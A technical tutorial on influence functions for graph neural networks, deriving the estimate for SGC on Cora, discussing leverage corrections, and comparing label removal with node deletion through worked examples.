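# Influence functions for tracing a graph model's predictions to individual training nodes

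## Graph neural networks and the question of which training nodes shaped a prediction

An influence function estimates, without refitting a model, how the model would change if one of its training examples had counted for slightly more or less, or had been absent. The idea comes from robust statistics and goes back to Frank Hampel's work in the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers now use it to trace predictions back to training data, for instance to find wrong labels or maliciously planted examples. In a graph neural network, the training examples are nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network or accounts in a social network. A node can affect a prediction through the label it contributed to training and through the information that flows along the edges linking it to other nodes. This makes influence harder to define and estimate for graphs than for separate images or rows of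 a table.

A training node is a node whose label enters the training loss, and a query node is the node whose prediction someone wants to explain. An influence score estimates how much a chosen output for the query node would change if one node were removed or re-weighted.

### Graphs, features and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In most graph-learning tasks, each node has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The most familiar example is Cora, a citation network that *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports is known as "the MNIST of graph-based learning", after the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and its 5,429 edges are citations. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) treats these citations as undirected links. Each paper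 has 1,433 features, each a 0 or 1 that records whether a particular word occurs in its title or abstract. Cora's edge count varies with the counting method. *A Binary Classification Social Network Dataset for Graph Machine Learning* (2025) lists 10,556 edges, nearly double, as expected if each link is stored once in each direction.

Every paper belongs to one of seven subfields of AI. The task, node classification, is to predict a paper's subfield from the words and the citations. Labels are deliberately scarce. The usual split, from *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (2016), has 20 training labels per class, for a total of 140, or about 5% of the nodes. Another 500 labelled papers are used for tuning and 1,000 for testing. Training still uses the words and citations of all 2,708 papers, including the 1,068 in none of these groups.

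Graph neural networks combine features and edges by message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out the general form as a common framework for at least eight earlier models. Each node $v$ has a vector $h_v^{(l)}$ at layer $l$, which at the start is just its features. A message function $M_l$ computes one message from each neighbour $u$, the node sums the messages, and an update function $U_l$ combines the sum with the node's current vector:

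$$h_v^{(l+1)} = U_l\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_l\big(h_v^{(l)}, h_u^{(l)}, e_{uv}\big)\Big).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge itself (Cora has none). After one layer, a node's vector depends on its direct neighbours, after two on their neighbours as well, and after $k$ layers on every node within $k$ steps, called the node's $k$-hop neighbourhood. Once trained, the model computes the query node's prediction without using the features of any paper outside that node's $k$-hop neighbourhood.

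*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collects 27,723 results from 885 papers. Among these results, message-passing networks still lead on predictions about single nodes, while graph transformers, which replace or supplement message passing with attention between nodes, have a slightly larger share of the best results on whole-graph tasks.

### From the graph convolutional network to logistic regression

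The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced, is a simple message-passing model. Each layer averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a non-linear function. If node $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, the averaging step is

$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}\,h_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\,h_j.$$

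If a paper has two neighbours, its own vector has weight 1/3. A neighbour with no other links has weight $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41, while a neighbour with four links has weight $1/\sqrt{15}$, about 0.26. A heavily cited paper therefore contributes less to each neighbour than a rarely cited one does.

Let $S$ be the matrix of all these averaging weights and $X$ the matrix of features, with one row per node. The two-layer GCN is then

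$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(S\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and softmax turns each node's seven class scores into probabilities. With the 16 hidden units that Kipf and Welling used, the two matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ hold 23,040 weights. Their model classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly. A multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that uses each paper's words and ignores the citations, reached 55.1%.

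The graph does not always help this much. Ritzert compared published graph methods with the best perceptron result on each dataset. On several datasets with text features, including PubMed, the graph methods reported in a given paper often failed to beat that result. On such data, the edges may affect the model's predictions less than its architecture suggests.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that most of the GCN's benefit comes from the averaging and little from the non-linear function. They removed ReLU between the layers. What remains inside the softmax is a plain product of matrices, which simplifies at once:

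$$S\,S\,X\,\Theta^{(1)}\Theta^{(2)} = S^2 X \Theta.$$

Here $\Theta^{(1)}$ and $\Theta^{(2)}$ are the weight matrices of the two layers, and a single matrix $\Theta$ replaces their product. For $K$ layers the model is $\mathrm{softmax}(S^K X \Theta)$, which Wu and colleagues named Simple Graph Convolution (SGC). $S^K X$ contains no weights, so it can be computed once before training. Each row, written $z_v$ for node $v$, is a smoothed feature vector: a weighted mixture of the word vectors of the papers within $K$ steps of $v$. Training is then multi-class logistic regression on these smoothed features. On Cora the model has 1,433 × 7 = 10,031 weights, plus seven if each class also gets a constant term.

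SGC loses little accuracy on citation networks. Wu and colleagues measured 81.0% for SGC on Cora, against 81.4% for their own runs of the GCN, and SGC scored a point higher than the GCN on Citeseer. It did much worse on a quantum-chemistry dataset, with an average error of 0.03 against 0.01 for more elaborate graph networks. SGC is therefore a fair substitute for a GCN on data like Cora, but a poor one where accuracy depends heavily on the non-linear part.

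SGC suits influence functions because its training loss is convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom, so any point where it stops falling is a lowest point overall. Logistic regression has this property because the usual classification loss is convex in the class scores, which are linear in $\Theta$. Merging the two weight matrices matters as much as removing ReLU, because a loss that depends on the product of two unknown matrices is generally not convex, even with no non-linear function between them. The GCN has both the matrix product and ReLU. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, therefore chose SGC for what they describe as the first attempt to derive influence functions for this family of models.

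### Training loss, gradient and Hessian

Training chooses the weights, written together as $\theta$, that make the training loss as small as possible. For SGC, Chen and colleagues write the loss as

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v \in V_{\text{train}}} \ell(z_v, y_v; \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

The sum covers only the $N$ training nodes, of which Cora has 140. $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the node's true class $y_v$. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. The last term penalises large weights, and the user sets its strength, $\lambda$.

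The gradient of $\ell$ lists how fast the loss at one node changes as each weight changes. In logistic regression it has a short form,

$$\nabla_\Theta\, \ell(z_v, y_v; \Theta) = z_v\,(p_v - y_v)^\top,$$

where $p_v$ holds the predicted probabilities for the seven classes and $y_v$ now stands for a vector with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. A training node that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty has a gradient close to zero. A node with a surprising label has a large one. At the lowest point of the training loss the average of these gradients and the gradient of the penalty cancel exactly, so taking one node's term away upsets the balance and the weights move to a new lowest point.

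How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian records. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives,

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v \in V_{\text{train}}} \nabla^2_\theta\, \ell(z_v, y_v; \theta) + \lambda I,$$

with one row and one column for every weight and with $I$ the identity matrix. Where the loss rises steeply on both sides of the minimum, a given change in the gradient shifts the minimum only slightly. Where the loss is nearly flat, the same change shifts it a long way. An influence function combines the inverse of this matrix with the gradients of the training node and the query node.

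Cora also shows why the penalty is needed. The seven class probabilities add up to one, so each training paper can contribute curvature in at most six directions, and 140 papers can contribute it in at most 840. The model has 10,031 weights, so without the penalty the loss would be flat in more than 9,000 directions and the Hessian would have no inverse. The term $\lambda I$ adds curvature in every direction and makes the minimum unique.

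### Nodes present in training and nodes that arrive later

*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) distinguishes two settings for node classification by what is present during training. In the transductive setting, the nodes to be classified are already in a single fixed graph. The standard Cora experiment is transductive because the smoothing uses the test papers' words and citations during training, while their labels stay hidden. In the inductive setting, the model classifies nodes, or whole graphs, that were absent during training. Hamilton and colleagues tested their model on new Reddit posts and on protein graphs that were absent from training.

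The same architecture can work in both settings. Wu and colleagues trained SGC transductively on citation networks, but on Reddit they trained it on a subgraph of the 152,000 training posts and tested it on the full graph of 233,000. No weight in $\Theta$ is specific to one node, so the trained weights apply to any new node with the same kind of features. In the transductive setting, a test paper may have influenced the weights by altering the smoothed features of nearby training papers, whereas a post that arrives after training cannot have influenced them.

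### What the prediction would have been without one node

The question behind influence scores is a counterfactual one: what would the model predict for this query node if node $i$ had been absent from training? The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining. One trains the model on all the data, trains it again without node $i$, and compares the results. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the method to Cook and Weisberg's work on regression in 1982 and define its result as a difference in loss, which for a query node $q$ is

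$$\ell(z_q, y_q; \hat\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z_q, y_q; \hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ are the weights trained on all training nodes and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ are the weights trained without node $i$. A positive value means the loss on the query rises when node $i$ is missing, so the node supported the label $y_q$. This label need not be the true one. If a paper's subfield is unknown, one can set $y_q$ to the class the model predicted and measure the support for that class.

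The question of which training nodes shaped a prediction has to be made precise before an estimate can be right or wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating*, break it into three choices, which are the output to measure, the change to make to the training data, and how the model responds to that change. They tested how much these choices matter using penalised logistic regression on small images of clothing, where they could compute the answers accurately. Ranking training examples by their effect on the query's loss gave a markedly different order from ranking them by their effect on its raw class score, and removing an example gave a different order from increasing its weight. Approximation error did not cause these differences. Graphs add a further ambiguity, because removing a node can mean dropping its label from the loss or deleting the node and its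 edges.

Most explanation methods for graph networks hold the trained weights fixed and identify the parts of the input that matter to the output, rather than the training nodes that shaped the weights. The tutorial *GNN Explainers 2.0* (Khan, Ke and colleagues) lists nodes, edges, subgraphs and features as the usual candidates. The best-known example, *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), learns a mask over the edges and features around the query node and keeps a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. In the paper's illustration, a network predicts that a person will take up basketball, and the explanation consists of friends who enjoy ball games. In a citation network, such a method cannot reveal that a mislabelled paper ten citations away shifted the weights during training, because that paper is not part of the query's input. Conversely, an unlabelled neighbour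 can be essential to the prediction without having contributed any term to the loss.

Leave-one-out retraining gives the reference answer because it removes the node and retrains the model, while an influence score only estimates the effect of doing so. It works for any kind of model, but it is slow, since covering all training nodes takes one run for each, plus one on the full data. For Cora that is 141 runs, which take under ten minutes at the four seconds that Kipf and Welling report for training a GCN. For the 152,000 training posts of the Reddit graph, four seconds per run would add up to a week, and larger models take far longer to train. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the retrained models can be stored and reused for further queries with little extra computation, though storage then grows with the number of training nodes times the number of weights.

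Random variation between runs adds further computation. Neural networks start from random weights and usually process the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can give predictions for the same query that differ by more than the effect of removing one node. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this error, but halving it takes about four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models to measure the effect of removing just 50 training examples from a small language model. It used 51 models for each of 50 random seeds, with the same starting weights and data order within each seed.

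SGC largely avoids this problem. With the penalty, its loss has a single minimum, which training to convergence reaches from any starting point. Wu and colleagues found that SGC's accuracy on Cora had a standard deviation of 0.0 percentage points over ten runs, compared with 0.4 for the GCN. If SGC is retrained without one node, the change in the prediction is therefore almost entirely due to that node, whereas for a GCN it also includes random variation between training runs.

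## The influence function for a single training example

An influence function replaces leave-one-out retraining with a derivative that measures how fast the trained parameters change as one example's weight in the training loss changes.

Hampel (1974) studied such derivatives to find out how far small changes in the data can move a statistical estimate. The approach treats an estimator as a function $T$ of the whole data distribution $P$. Moving a small share $t$ of the distribution onto a single value $x$ changes the estimate, and the influence function is the initial rate of change:

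$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\, T\big((1-t)P + t\,\delta_x\big)\Big|_{t=0},$$

where $\delta_x$ is a distribution with all its mass at $x$. When $T$ is the mean, this rate is $x$ minus the mean. It has no upper limit, so one sufficiently extreme observation can move a mean by any amount.

Statisticians soon applied the idea to single data points in regression. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed a measure of how much each point contributes to a least-squares fit. The usual reference for the formula derived below is Cook and Weisberg (1982), *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) brought the formula into modern machine learning and used it to trace the loss on a test example back to the training data.

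### From a re-weighted loss to an influence score

Take $N$ independent training examples and write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$. The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the average of these losses plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, as for SGC. Now add $\varepsilon$ times one example's loss, and let $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the weights that minimise the total:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \big[L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\big].$$

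Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the trained weights $\hat\theta$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/N$ makes the example count twice, and setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes the example by canceling its term in the average.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\varepsilon$ near zero

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

The left side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is also zero:

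$$\big[\nabla^2 L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))\big]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the second matrix vanishes and the first is the Hessian $H$. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

This slope is exact. The approximation enters when one follows it in a straight line from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = -1/N$:

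$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Let $f(\theta)$ be the output of interest for a query $q$, such as its loss, the probability of one class, or a margin (the lead of one class's score over its rivals). By the chain rule, $f$ changes by approximately its gradient times the shift in the weights. This product is the influence score:

$$\mathcal{I}(i, q) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) \approx f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

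Publications differ on the sign of the influence score. Here and in all later sections, a score estimates the value of $f$ without the training example minus its value with the example. If $f$ is the query's loss, a positive score means the example supports the query's label, as in leave-one-out retraining. If $f$ is a margin or the probability of that label, a supporting example has a negative score because removing it lowers $f$.

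Koh and Liang define influence by up-weighting instead:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{up,loss}} = -\nabla \ell_q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying Koh and Liang's influence value by $-1/N$ gives the removal score for the query's loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows Koh and Liang's sign convention, so a positive influence value marks a harmful example. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead use positive values for helpful examples.

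Setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes an example's loss but leaves the divisor at $N$, so the penalty becomes a little stronger relative to the average of the remaining $N-1$ losses, by about 0.7% for Cora's 140 training nodes. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, so that removing an example also removes its share of the penalty. This matches retraining on an average over $N-1$ examples with $\lambda$ unchanged. The gradient of each example's loss then has an extra term $\lambda\hat\theta$, which adds the same amount to every training example's score for a given query, so the ranking of the examples doesn't change.

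### The formula in logistic regression

For two classes coded as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, with feature vectors $x$, the score for the query's loss is

$$\mathcal{I}(i,q) = \frac{1}{N}\; y_q y_i \;\sigma(-y_q \hat\theta^\top x_q)\;\sigma(-y_i \hat\theta^\top x_i)\; x_q^\top H^{-1} x_i .$$

Each $\sigma$ term is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class, so mislabelled and ambiguous examples tend to have the most influence.

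The last factor measures how similar the two feature vectors are. The inverse Hessian adjusts this similarity for the rest of the training data by giving more weight to directions in which the other examples vary little.

Koh and Liang tested the effect of the inverse Hessian on a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the plain product $x_q^\top x_i$. With the full formula, many training 7s were harmful. Cora's smoothed word features are never negative either, so without the inverse Hessian, every training paper from the query's class would appear to support that class.

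### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose we estimate the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average of $\ell_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}(\theta - x_i)^2$, with no penalty. The minimum is at $\hat\theta = 4$. The gradient for the last point is $4 - 10 = -6$, and every second derivative is 1, so $H = 1$. Therefore $d\hat\theta/d\varepsilon = 6$, which agrees with Hampel's influence function for the mean, $10 - 4$.

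The influence estimate for removing 10 is $\frac{1}{4} \times (-6) = -1.5$. The true change is $-2$, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

In this case one can write down the whole curve that the influence function approximates with a straight line:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \frac{4 + 10\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}.$$

The curve is steeper for negative $\varepsilon$ than for positive $\varepsilon$. Counting the 10 twice raises the mean to 5.2, a change of 1.2, while the straight-line estimate of the change is 1.5. The influence function therefore overstates the effect of duplicating the point and understates the effect of removing it.

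Dividing the estimate by $1 - \frac{1}{4}$ gives $-2$ exactly. The subtracted quarter is the point's leverage, which for a mean is $1/N$ for every point. The same division corrects the estimates for the other three points:

| Point removed | Actual change in the mean | Influence estimate | Estimate divided by 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
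| 10 | −2.00 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

All four influence estimates are too small by the same factor, so they still rank the points correctly.

Estimating the change in a query's loss adds a further error, because the chain rule also treats the loss as linear. Suppose the query has the value 3. Its loss is 0.5 at both the original mean of 4 and the new mean of 2, so removing the 10 has no effect on it. The influence score is nevertheless $1 \times (-1.5) = -1.5$, and using the exact shift of $-2$ would increase the error. Evaluating the loss at the estimated new mean, instead of using its gradient, avoids this error. Raw class scores in logistic regression do not have this problem, because they are linear in the weights.

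### Leverage and the one-step Newton correction

The influence estimate for the mean is too small because it accounts for the removed point's gradient but leaves that point's curvature in the Hessian $H$. In the example above, each point supplies a quarter of the curvature. The loss for the remaining three points is therefore flatter than $H$ implies, and its minimum lies further from the original mean than the estimate predicts.

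A single Newton step corrects for this. Newton's method approximates a loss by a quadratic with the same gradient and curvature at the current point, then jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. Applied to the loss without example $i$ and started from $\hat\theta$, one step gives

$$\hat\theta^{\mathrm{NS}}_{-i} - \hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\Big(H - \frac{1}{N}\nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

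This expression differs from the influence estimate only in using the Hessian of the reduced data. Koh and Liang derive a version of it, with $H + \varepsilon\nabla^2\ell_i$ inside the inverse, before they drop the $\varepsilon$ term. For a quadratic loss, such as least squares, one Newton step reaches the new minimum exactly.

In linear and two-class logistic regression the correction reduces to a single number. Each example contributes curvature only along its own feature vector, and its gradient points along the same line. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix after such a change, then gives

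$$\hat\theta^{\mathrm{NS}}_{-i} - \hat\theta = \frac{1}{1-h_i}\cdot\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta), \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{N}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. In linear regression the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is absent. The leverage $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1. It is the largest share of the total curvature, in any direction, that comes from this one example. At a leverage of 0.05, the influence estimate is 5% smaller than the Newton step. At 0.9, it is only a tenth of the Newton step.

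Examples with unusual features have high leverage, and so do most examples when the training set is small relative to the number of weights. Without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of weights $d$, so their average over the $N$ training examples is $d/N$. On Cora, SGC has far more weights than training nodes, so the strength of the penalty largely determines how much the influence estimate understates the true effect.

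Cora has seven classes, so a node's curvature no longer lies along a single direction, and we multiply by the inverse of a 7 × 7 matrix instead of dividing by $1-h_i$. This still takes little compute, but it can change the direction of the shift as well as its length.

### Evidence on the correction

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes the corrected estimate as a direct replacement for the usual one. For a single example, the rescaled influence function is the Newton step. For a group, it is the sum of the members' separate Newton steps, which avoids inverting a new Hessian for every group.

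One study compared influence functions with a rescaled version on five two-class tasks with images, emails and sound recordings. In each task, a logistic regression was trained, then retrained after removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Influence functions usually underestimated the resulting changes. The rescaled estimates came much closer, though they still had visible errors on the sound recordings. Rescaling added negligible computing time.

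In another experiment, they removed single examples. They added a test image of a car or truck to the training set with the wrong label, then estimated how removing it would change the model's output for the same image. Influence functions again tended to underestimate the effect, and rescaling brought the estimates much closer to the actual values. A search for planted examples could therefore miss some if it relied on the uncorrected size of the scores.

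The correction matters less for ranking when all examples have similar leverage, as in the four-number example. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this to explain why influence estimates often correlate well with actual effects but are too small. The correlation is not guaranteed, however. When they trained a model to distinguish cats from dogs, groups of examples chosen in different ways needed different correction factors, and influence functions ranked the groups in the wrong order.

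Influence functions became less accurate as the number of film reviews in a sentiment dataset fell towards the number of features. On images of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples, they were accurate only with a strong penalty. SGC on Cora is closer to the image case, so the correction is the better choice there when the size of an effect matters.

A later paper by the same researchers, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), derives how quickly the errors shrink as the data grow. It analyses logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, removing one typical example gives these magnitudes:

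| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Actual shift in the weights | $\sqrt{d}/N$ |
| Error of the Newton step | $d/N^2$ |
| Gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step | $d^{3/2}/N^2$ |

The relative error is then about $d/N$ for the influence function and about $\sqrt{d}/N$ for the Newton step. The first is of the same order as the average leverage. With 100 features and 100,000 examples, the errors are roughly 0.1% and 0.01%. The proof requires $N$ to be much larger than $d^2$, where both methods are accurate. It explains why the Newton step is more accurate but gives no error estimate for a dataset as small as Cora.

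TRAK is an attribution method for large networks that replaces the network with a linear approximation and compresses its gradients. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the formula with the correction, the $1-h_i$ denominator, matches leave-one-out retraining of the linearised model with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the linear approximation itself can cause an error as large as the influence being estimated.

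In their simulation with three classes and 200 parameters, they measured how much removing a training example changed the model's output for that example. The 5th percentile of the absolute changes was 0.111 when they retrained the original model and 0.1802 when they retrained the linearised one. The leverage formula gave 0.1803, almost exactly the linearised result.

Tong and colleagues also note that TRAK's developers left out the denominator because it had little effect on performance in their tests. This was probably because the tests relied on rankings, which a factor shared by all examples cannot change. The result is compatible with the large corrections Rubinstein and Hopkins observed, since they compared the sizes of effects and often worked with few examples per feature. Tong and colleagues' main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes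 SGC on Cora.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The derivation assumes a strictly convex training loss with an invertible Hessian, so that the weights without example $i$ are uniquely defined. The penalty guarantees both properties for logistic regression, but a neural network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues.

Earlier error bounds required a minimum amount of curvature at every setting of the weights. Logistic regression without a penalty fails this condition because its curvature falls towards zero as the weights grow. Adding a penalty of strength $\lambda$ restores the minimum, but these bounds grow in proportion to $1/\lambda^3$ and become useless when the penalty is weak. Rubinstein and Hopkins's bound requires sufficient curvature only near the end of the Newton step, and a Hessian that changes slowly along the step.

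The derivation also requires training to have reached the minimum, since it sets $\nabla L(\hat\theta)$ to zero. If training stops early, a gradient $g$ remains. Koh and Liang show that a Newton step on the re-weighted loss then moves the weights by approximately

$$-H^{-1}g - \varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

The first term is the progress that further training would have made anyway. It is the same for every example, so the influence term can still rank the training examples when $g$ is small. A comparison with a fully retrained model will also include this extra progress, unless the original model continues training too.

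The loss must be smooth enough to have second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a support vector machine, whose hinge loss, like ReLU, consists of two straight lines joined at a corner. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it doesn't show how close an example is to it, and influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but replaced the hinge with a smooth approximation in the influence calculation, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.95.

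Finally, the change must be small enough for the linear approximation to stay accurate. A small $1/N$ helps, but low leverage is the more direct condition. Koh and Liang's test on all ten handwritten digits was favourable in this respect because it used 55,000 training images, 7,840 weights and a penalty. For one misclassified test image, they removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

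All of this applies to independent examples, where removing one changes only one term of the loss. Dropping a paper's label from SGC's training loss meets this condition because the smoothed features of every other paper stay the same. Deleting the paper and its citations also changes the smoothed features of nearby training papers, so several terms of the loss change, and re-weighting one term cannot reproduce the effect.

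## What it means to remove a node from a graph

Removing a node from a graph can mean removing it from the loss, the training graph, the prediction graph, or some combination of these. Four of these options correspond to questions people ask in practice.

Let $f(\theta, G)$ be the output for the query node when a model with weights $\theta$ runs on graph $G$, and let $G\setminus i$ be the graph without node $i$ and its edges. As before, $\hat\theta$ are the weights trained on the full graph with every loss term. The weights $\hat\theta_{-i}$ are trained on the full graph without node $i$'s loss term, and $\hat\theta_{G\setminus i}$ are trained on $G\setminus i$. In each case, node $i$'s influence is the output in the table minus the original output $f(\hat\theta, G)$.

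| Intervention | Output without the node | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Label removal | $f(\hat\theta_{-i},\, G)$ | What did the model learn from this node's label? |
| Training-only deletion | $f(\hat\theta_{G\setminus i},\, G)$ | What did the model learn because this node was in the training graph? |
| Full deletion | $f(\hat\theta_{G\setminus i},\, G\setminus i)$ | What would the model predict if this node had never existed? |
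| Prediction-only deletion | $f(\hat\theta,\, G\setminus i)$ | How much does the trained model depend on this node now? |

Label removal changes one term of the loss and leaves every node's features and edges unchanged. It suits someone who doubts a paper's label but trusts its text and citations. Training-only deletion also removes the node's features and edges during training, which changes the smoothed features of the remaining training nodes. The node is restored before prediction, so the query receives the same input as in the original model. Both interventions therefore measure only the parameter shift, the part of an effect that comes from learning different weights.

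Prediction-only deletion keeps the weights and measures only the propagation effect, which comes from changed message paths. A social network could use it to find out how its classifier's output would change if an account closed tomorrow. Full deletion combines both kinds of effect. A user could use it to find out what the classifier would predict about a friend if the user had never joined. If a node arrives after training, it did not affect the weights, so full deletion gives the same result as prediction-only deletion, and the other two interventions have no effect.

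In a GCN or SGC model with $K$ layers, a node's features travel at most $K$ steps, but deleting the node can change predictions up to $K+1$ steps away. This is because each neighbour of the deleted node loses a link, and the weight of a neighbour's messages depends on how many links it has. If a model averages all neighbours equally, the limit is $K$ steps.

### A graph with three nodes

A made-up example shows how much the four answers can differ. Three nodes form a line, $a - i - q$, with features 1, 3 and 2. Nodes $a$ and $i$ have the training labels 4 and 8, and $q$ is the query. Each node averages its feature with its neighbours' features once, with equal weights, which gives $z_a = 2$, $z_i = 2$ and $z_q = 2.5$. The model predicts $\theta z$ with a single weight $\theta$, and training minimises the squared error without a penalty. The best weight is 3, so the prediction for $q$ is 7.5.

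| Intervention on $i$ | Weight $\theta$ | $z_q$ | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | |
| Label removal | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Training-only deletion | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | +2.5 |
| Full deletion | 4 | 2 | 8 | +0.5 |
| Prediction-only deletion | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1.5 |

Without the label of $i$, the model fits only $a$, and the weight falls to $4/2 = 2$. Deleting $i$ from the training graph also removes the feature 3 from $a$'s average, so $a$'s smoothed feature drops to 1 and the weight rises to $4/1 = 4$. Label removal and training-only deletion therefore move the prediction by the same amount in opposite directions.

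The influence function from the previous section estimates a change of −1.25 here. The leverage of $i$ is one half, and dividing the estimate by $1 - \frac{1}{2}$ gives −2.5, the exact effect of label removal. No such correction gives the other three answers, because re-weighting the loss term of $i$ cannot change $z_a$ or $z_q$.

The one exception is when no other training node lies within $K+1$ steps of $i$. Deleting $i$ from the training graph then changes no other term of the loss, so training-only deletion and label removal produce the same weights, and the ordinary influence function estimates the effect of both.

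### Nodes without labels

If $i$ had no training label, the model would fit $a$ alone, with a weight of 2 and a prediction of 5 for $q$. Label removal would have no effect because $i$ would have no loss term to drop. Training-only deletion would raise the prediction by 5, full deletion would raise it by 3, and prediction-only deletion would lower it by 1.

On Cora, 2,568 of the 2,708 papers therefore have zero influence under label removal, wherever they are in the graph. Under deletion, an unlabelled paper can affect the weights if it is within $K+1$ steps of a training node, and the message paths if it is within $K+1$ steps of the query. Chen and colleagues account for this difference in their node deletion formula, which has one part for the node's own loss term and another for the changed features of training nodes. The first part is zero for an unlabelled node.

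*Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) also distinguishes labelled nodes, which contribute supervision and affect other nodes through message passing, from unlabelled nodes, which contribute only through message passing. It therefore splits each node into several "players" in a cooperative game and values their contributions separately.

### The learning signal and the overall signal

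Antonelli and Bojchevski (2025), in *Node-Level Data Valuation on Graphs*, name two of these effects. They train a model on a graph with some nodes removed. If they restore those nodes for evaluation, they measure the learning signal, which for a single node is the effect of training-only deletion. If they leave the nodes out, they measure the overall signal, the effect of full deletion. The two effects are the same for independent examples such as images, because a training image is not used in predictions for test images once training is over.

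Antonelli and Bojchevski also choose which nodes are candidates for deletion, either only the training nodes (the "train" setting) or every node (the "all" setting). Even in the "train" setting, deleting a node removes its features and edges as well as its label. Their values therefore don't measure the effect of removing only the label in either setting, which they list as a direction for future work.

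Methods that measure what adding a node contributes give values with the opposite sign to those used here. Most of these methods also average each node's contribution over many subsets of the graph. Apart from sign, the values equal the effect of deleting one node from the complete graph only in the leave-one-out case.

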